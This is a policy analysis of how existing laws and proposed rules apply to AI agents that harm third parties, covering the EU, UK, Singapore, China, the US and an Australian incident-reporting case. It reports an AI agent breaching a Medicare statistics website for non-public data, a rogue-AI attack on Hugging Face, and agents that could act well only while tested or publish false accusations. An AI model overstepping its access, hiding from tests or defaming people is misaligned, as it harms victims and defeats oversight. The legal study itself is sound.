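Very few binding rules deal specifically with agents. By December 2026 governments were mostly applying older rules, written for AI systems in general or for regulated firms. These rules mainly bind companies that train models and businesses that use them, so they seldom apply to someone who runs an agent at home. They also do little for people harmed by agents. Companies that must report an incident usually report it to a government office, which doesn't have to tell the person affected.

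### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no category for agents. It regulates AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models inside them, and an agent involves both. The company that trains the model must document the training and give information to businesses that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. For such a model, the company must also evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

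Reed and colleagues point out that the information developers pass on is generic. A developer has to describe known biases in its training data, but not how one customer's use of the model might cause harm. People who build an agent may therefore learn what the model can do, but not how it behaves once it has an email account and a goal.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers must test and document these systems and design them for human oversight. Businesses that use them must have competent people supervise them and must suspend them if risks appear. A system is high-risk mainly if its intended purpose is on a list that covers areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Writing emails isn't on the list, so an agent sold for general office work usually isn't high-risk, but it can be if the emails serve a listed purpose.

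| What the agent is meant to do | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ask suppliers for prices, or thank a programmer | No |
| Read job applications and reject candidates | Yes, as a recruitment tool |
| Write to voters to influence how they vote | Yes, because voters read its output directly |
| Plan a political campaign's schedule | No, because voters never see its output |

An operator who uses a general-purpose agent for a listed purpose can also take on the provider's duties. A small employer who uses OpenClaw to screen job applications could have to do the same testing and documentation as a software company. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of these duties until December 2027.

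The main duty the EU AI Act imposes for an ordinary emailing agent is to disclose that it is an AI. The Act also prohibits deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, but few unwanted emails do that. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation.

The European Commission's guidelines on disclosure are the clearest official guidance on agents. A voluntary code of practice for the largest models lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. Neither document helps an operator decide when an agent may write to strangers.

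### Singapore, the United Kingdom and China

Singapore's media and technology regulator published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 for organisations that use agents. It advises them to limit an agent's powers before using it, keep people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and help users understand it. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as sending communications. A company that followed this advice would have somebody read an agent's emails before they went out. The framework is voluntary, but its best use for third parties may be as evidence in court of what a careful operator would have done.

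The UK relies on its existing regulators, who oversee companies' use of AI more than its development. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this preference back to 2018. It notes that the Labour government elected in 2024 promised rules for the most advanced AI but had not introduced them by mid-2025. The government does not appear to have passed any since.

British regulators' powers depend on the sector an agent works in. In financial services, firms must achieve certain outcomes for customers, and senior managers are personally responsible for their part in that. A 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) nevertheless warned that regulators might be unable to identify anyone responsible for an AI's decision. Reed and colleagues describe a different problem for Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. In its investigation of the social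 network X, Ofcom could examine how X dealt with illegal AI-generated images on the network but not how the separate Grok service created them. They also ask what would happen if a company told an agent to promote its business and the agent prompted a platform's own AI to write the posts. The act covers content that users generate or share, and it isn't obvious who the user would be.

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures on generative AI have made companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the content the services generate. If a company finds a customer using its service illegally, it must warn or cut off the customer and report it. Companies must also handle complaints from the public, which on paper gives a stranger more recourse than the EU or Singapore does. But the measures also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so the same duties serve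 state censorship. The measures apply to an agent sold as an online service, but not to one that a hobbyist builds for private use.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

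These laws are about disasters. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that the Californian and New York laws both refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The list does not include defamation or harassment. Comparing the model's conduct to a human's lets legislators describe a crime without deciding whether software can commit one.

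Congress has not passed a general law on agents. NIST is working on agent security and identity, but its standards are voluntary. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026. The effect of any override on third parties would depend heavily on its wording. One limited to safety rules for large models would not affect ordinary negligence and defamation claims, while a broader one might remove California's rule that defendants can't use an agent's autonomy as a defense.

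| Rules | Who owes the duties | Binding? | What a third party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models and systems, and some businesses that use them | Yes | A right to complain to an authority |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use agents | No | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| UK sector rules | Firms that a regulator already supervises | Yes | A complaint to that regulator |
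| China's Interim Measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Yes | A complaints channel that the company must run |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Yes | A way to report an incident to the state |
| US federal standards for agents | Nobody | No | Nothing directly |

### Who had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach?

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was researching medical spending and was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

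| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach internally | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials find out | After the email of 10 September | 9 days |

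OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs. It sent its email to an inbox where the public reports security problems, and nobody saw it until the next day's check. In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or other personal information.

No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to send even that. *Part 4 Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) Scheme*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, explains that the duty to report data breaches falls on organisations that must keep personal information secure. In this case, that organisation was Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach. It would have had to notify people only if the breach was likely to cause them serious harm, and nothing suggests that the agent took anyone's personal data.

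Criminal law was not much help either. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes that prosecutors must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult when a model acted by itself.

SB 53 probably did not require a report from OpenAI, although the company is based in California. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face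 in July either, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after that attack.

Services Australia might not have learned of even a reportable incident. California's emergency office receives the reports and may share them with other parts of government, but it has no duty to tell the victim. CalMatters notes that the reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

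The EU's code of practice also does little to ensure that companies tell victims about incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code report serious incidents to authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks. They must also give outsiders, including victims, a way to report incidents to them.

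The EU's data protection law, by contrast, requires an organisation to tell people directly about a breach that puts them at high risk. But the duty falls on whoever was responsible for the data, so it would not have applied to OpenAI as the intruder. It could apply to an operator whose own agent emailed someone's medical file to the wrong person.

### What should a reporting duty require?

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this acceptance has not yet created any duty.

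The Australian government plans legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" crime for companies that develop a harmful model and don't take reasonable steps against the harm. Prosecutors would avoid the difficulty of proving intent, because they would have to show only what the company failed to do.

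A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened most of the delay, which came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. If OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the email forward to 27 August, still 69 days after the breach. Such a deadline may even give companies a reason to look less carefully. Reed and colleagues warn that thorough monitoring produces evidence against the firm that does it, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. A duty to report should therefore come with a duty to check the logs.

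Some protection for companies that report incidents promptly would also help. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to explore such protections, including for reports of near misses.

Most plans still have companies report only to the government. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies promptly notify a government agency, because the proposal focuses on national security. That makes sense for a cyberattack on a power grid, but it would do little to help a police department with a false tip in its files, or a charity that received invented endorsements, unless the agency passed the report on.

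The best argument against notifying victims directly is that a company that reviews billions of runs may find thousands of harmless oddities, and people would soon ignore warnings sent in such numbers. The duty could be limited to cases where an agent entered a system without permission, gave false information to a public body or published a false claim about someone. The company should also have to reach a person who can act on the warning. Services Australia runs a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

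### A test case for the main proposals

Suppose a hobbyist runs a free agent framework at home with a downloaded model. The agent keeps a blog and publishes a post that falsely accuses a local builder of fraud. The hobbyist didn't ask for the post, hasn't read it and has little money. The builder loses customers. Current rules protect people in the builder's position least, so this case is a useful test of the proposals below. Most of them were designed for larger dangers, and a proposal that fails the test may still be a good idea.

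### Agents that refuse to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents built only to obey their users. A human employee ordered to commit a crime may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent of this kind has neither. They therefore propose that the law impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights, and that developers train agents to comply. They think the case for making this compulsory is strongest for agents that do government work.

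Kolt calls the wider research field "legal alignment" and gives the example of a startup founder who hands the company's work to three unsupervised agents. One scrapes websites whose terms may forbid it, another borrows ideas from patents, and the third writes glowing forecasts for investors. Each might break the law without being told to. The agents' behaviour will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever courts decide about their legal status.

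The builder's case resembles Kolt's example more than a henchman's crime, because the hobbyist ordered nothing illegal. To refuse, the agent would have to recognise that its post was unlawful. That depends on whether the builder committed fraud, and the agent is wrong about that. AI Village's agents sincerely repeated a false endorsement to dozens of charities, and a commitment to obey the law would not have corrected the error in their notes. Whether the post is unlawful also depends on the country. In England the person who published an accusation generally has to prove it true, while in the United States the person accused usually has to prove it false.

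Requiring human approval for posts about named people would stop this post. That requirement is stricter than the law, and it would slow down an agent helping a tenant publish accurate complaints about a landlord. The delay seems justified because it lets someone check the facts.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that the hobbyist controls the model. Anyone can download a model that lacks this training, or download one that has it and retrain it until it stops refusing. Kolt adds that legislators wrote existing law for humans, so even a perfectly obedient agent might follow rules that fit it badly. Law-following design looks most useful where a company hosts the model and a user tells the agent to do something plainly criminal.

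### Responsibility for firms and their suppliers

Reed and colleagues start with firms that already have a regulator, such as banks, which generally can't escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm. When the Dutch tax authority wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, it argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence. But Reed and colleagues think it is unsatisfactory to place every risk on the firm when its suppliers have much of the necessary knowledge.

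One proposal would make three changes. First, regulators would extend some duties to AI suppliers, either directly or by requiring firms to put certain terms in their contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already does this for outsourced computing, where suppliers must cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data. Second, agents would be supervised while they are running, probably with other AI systems doing much of the monitoring. Third, an agent would have to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard for self-driving cars, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

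None of this applies to the hobbyist, who has no regulator. The human standard could still help the builder in court, because a person who published an accusation of fraud without checking it would be careless, and the same test would count against whoever was responsible for the agent.

The standard is less reassuring when an agent does far more work than a person. Suppose one post in a thousand contains a false accusation, whoever writes it. A blogger who publishes five posts a week would make one about every four years, while an agent that publishes 500 a week would make one every two weeks. Regulators would have to limit the total harm as well as the error rate.

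Reed and colleagues concede that the people who understand these systems best mostly work for the companies that sell them, so regulators may depend on the suppliers they are supposed to supervise. Suppliers would also face overlapping and sometimes contradictory demands from every country whose firms they serve.

### One framework for the whole UK

A bank that uses an agent in Britain may answer to the FCA for its advice, to the Information Commissioner for its use of personal data and to Ofcom for what it lets users post. The government admitted in its 2021 AI strategy that separate regulators might produce inconsistent or overlapping rules, according to Ritchie and colleagues. They want updated legal frameworks for agents and a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

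Parliament could pass one statute that makes operators answerable for their agents in every sector and creates a single office for complaints. Builders would then know the rule and which office to go to. This would be an improvement, because a person harmed by a hobbyist's agent now has no obvious regulator.

However, the same rule would have to suit a hospital, a bank and someone writing a blog at home. A rule detailed enough to protect patients would overwhelm the blogger, while one general enough for everyone might add little to the law of negligence. Like the builder, the complaints office would also first have to find out who runs the agent. A regulator for advanced AI development would not solve that problem either, because hobbyists don't develop advanced AI.

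### Licences and limits

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Safety tests may not work on these agents, they argued, because an agent that can recognise a test can behave well until it is over. They proposed that governments control the computing power and other resources needed to build such agents.

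This proposal addresses the danger behind the July attack on Hugging Face better than it does the builder's problem. Publishing a false blog post takes very little planning, and models far below any likely limit can do it. A licence required only before sale also would not have covered the Medicare breach, since OpenAI was running that agent internally. To prevent such incidents, developers would have to obtain a licence before testing a model with internet access.

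Opponents argue that licences would protect the largest companies from competition, because those companies can most easily afford the paperwork. The level of ability at which a model would need a licence is also hard to define, since a model's abilities depend partly on the tools and software around it.

Governments could instead license operators, as they license drivers, which would at least cover hobbyists. But everyone who runs a free program on a home computer would have to register, and the people most likely to do so are those who would be careful anyway. That burden seems out of proportion to the risk from an agent that sends a few enquiries a month.

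### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would cover damages that a hobbyist running an agent can't pay, a problem the other proposals mostly ignore. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance, but the EU never passed one.

Motor insurance provides a model. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car must pay people it injures and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A fund that all motor insurers pay into compensates the victims of drivers who are uninsured or can't be traced. A similar fund for agents, perhaps paid for by the companies that sell models and hosting, could compensate the builder even if nobody found the hobbyist.

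The premiums might be low. If one hobby agent in 10,000 caused $20,000 of damage each year, the expected cost would be $2 per agent, less than the cost of administration. But insurers have no reliable figure for how often agents harm strangers, so they might charge far more or refuse to cover agents that publish anything.

Fraud is a more serious objection. Faking a car crash requires a car and usually some damage to it, but two friends could fake a defamation claim by having one run an anonymous agent that insults the other. A fund that paid for harm by untraced agents would attract such claims, and it would have to require proof of financial loss, which many people with a damaged reputation can't provide. Insurance for identified businesses that use agents to deal with the public looks much more workable, though it would not help the builder.

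### Is general law enough?

Sceptics of special AI laws can point out that defamation law already prohibits the post about the builder, whether a person, a newspaper or a machine wrote it. Judges can adapt that law case by case, whereas a statute about agents may be out of date before it takes effect. The AI Act gives this view some support. Reed and colleagues criticise it for fixing detailed procedures that may not suit a particular use while missing risks that nobody anticipated in 2024.

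The sceptics are largely right about what the law should prohibit. Nearly every serious wrong an agent could do to a stranger seems to be unlawful already when a person does it deliberately. The main exception is unwanted email that sells nothing, and a rule against it could cover all automated senders, not only agents.

They are less convincing about the steps needed before a court can apply the law. The builder has to notice the post, learn that an agent wrote it, find the hobbyist, show what the hobbyist should have done and collect the money. Services Australia could not complete even the first step without OpenAI's help. General law mostly depends on victims knowing they have been wronged and on someone being able to find the wrongdoer. Rules on agent identifiers, record-keeping and notice to victims would provide some of that information without creating a new offence, though a hobbyist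 determined to stay hidden could evade them too.
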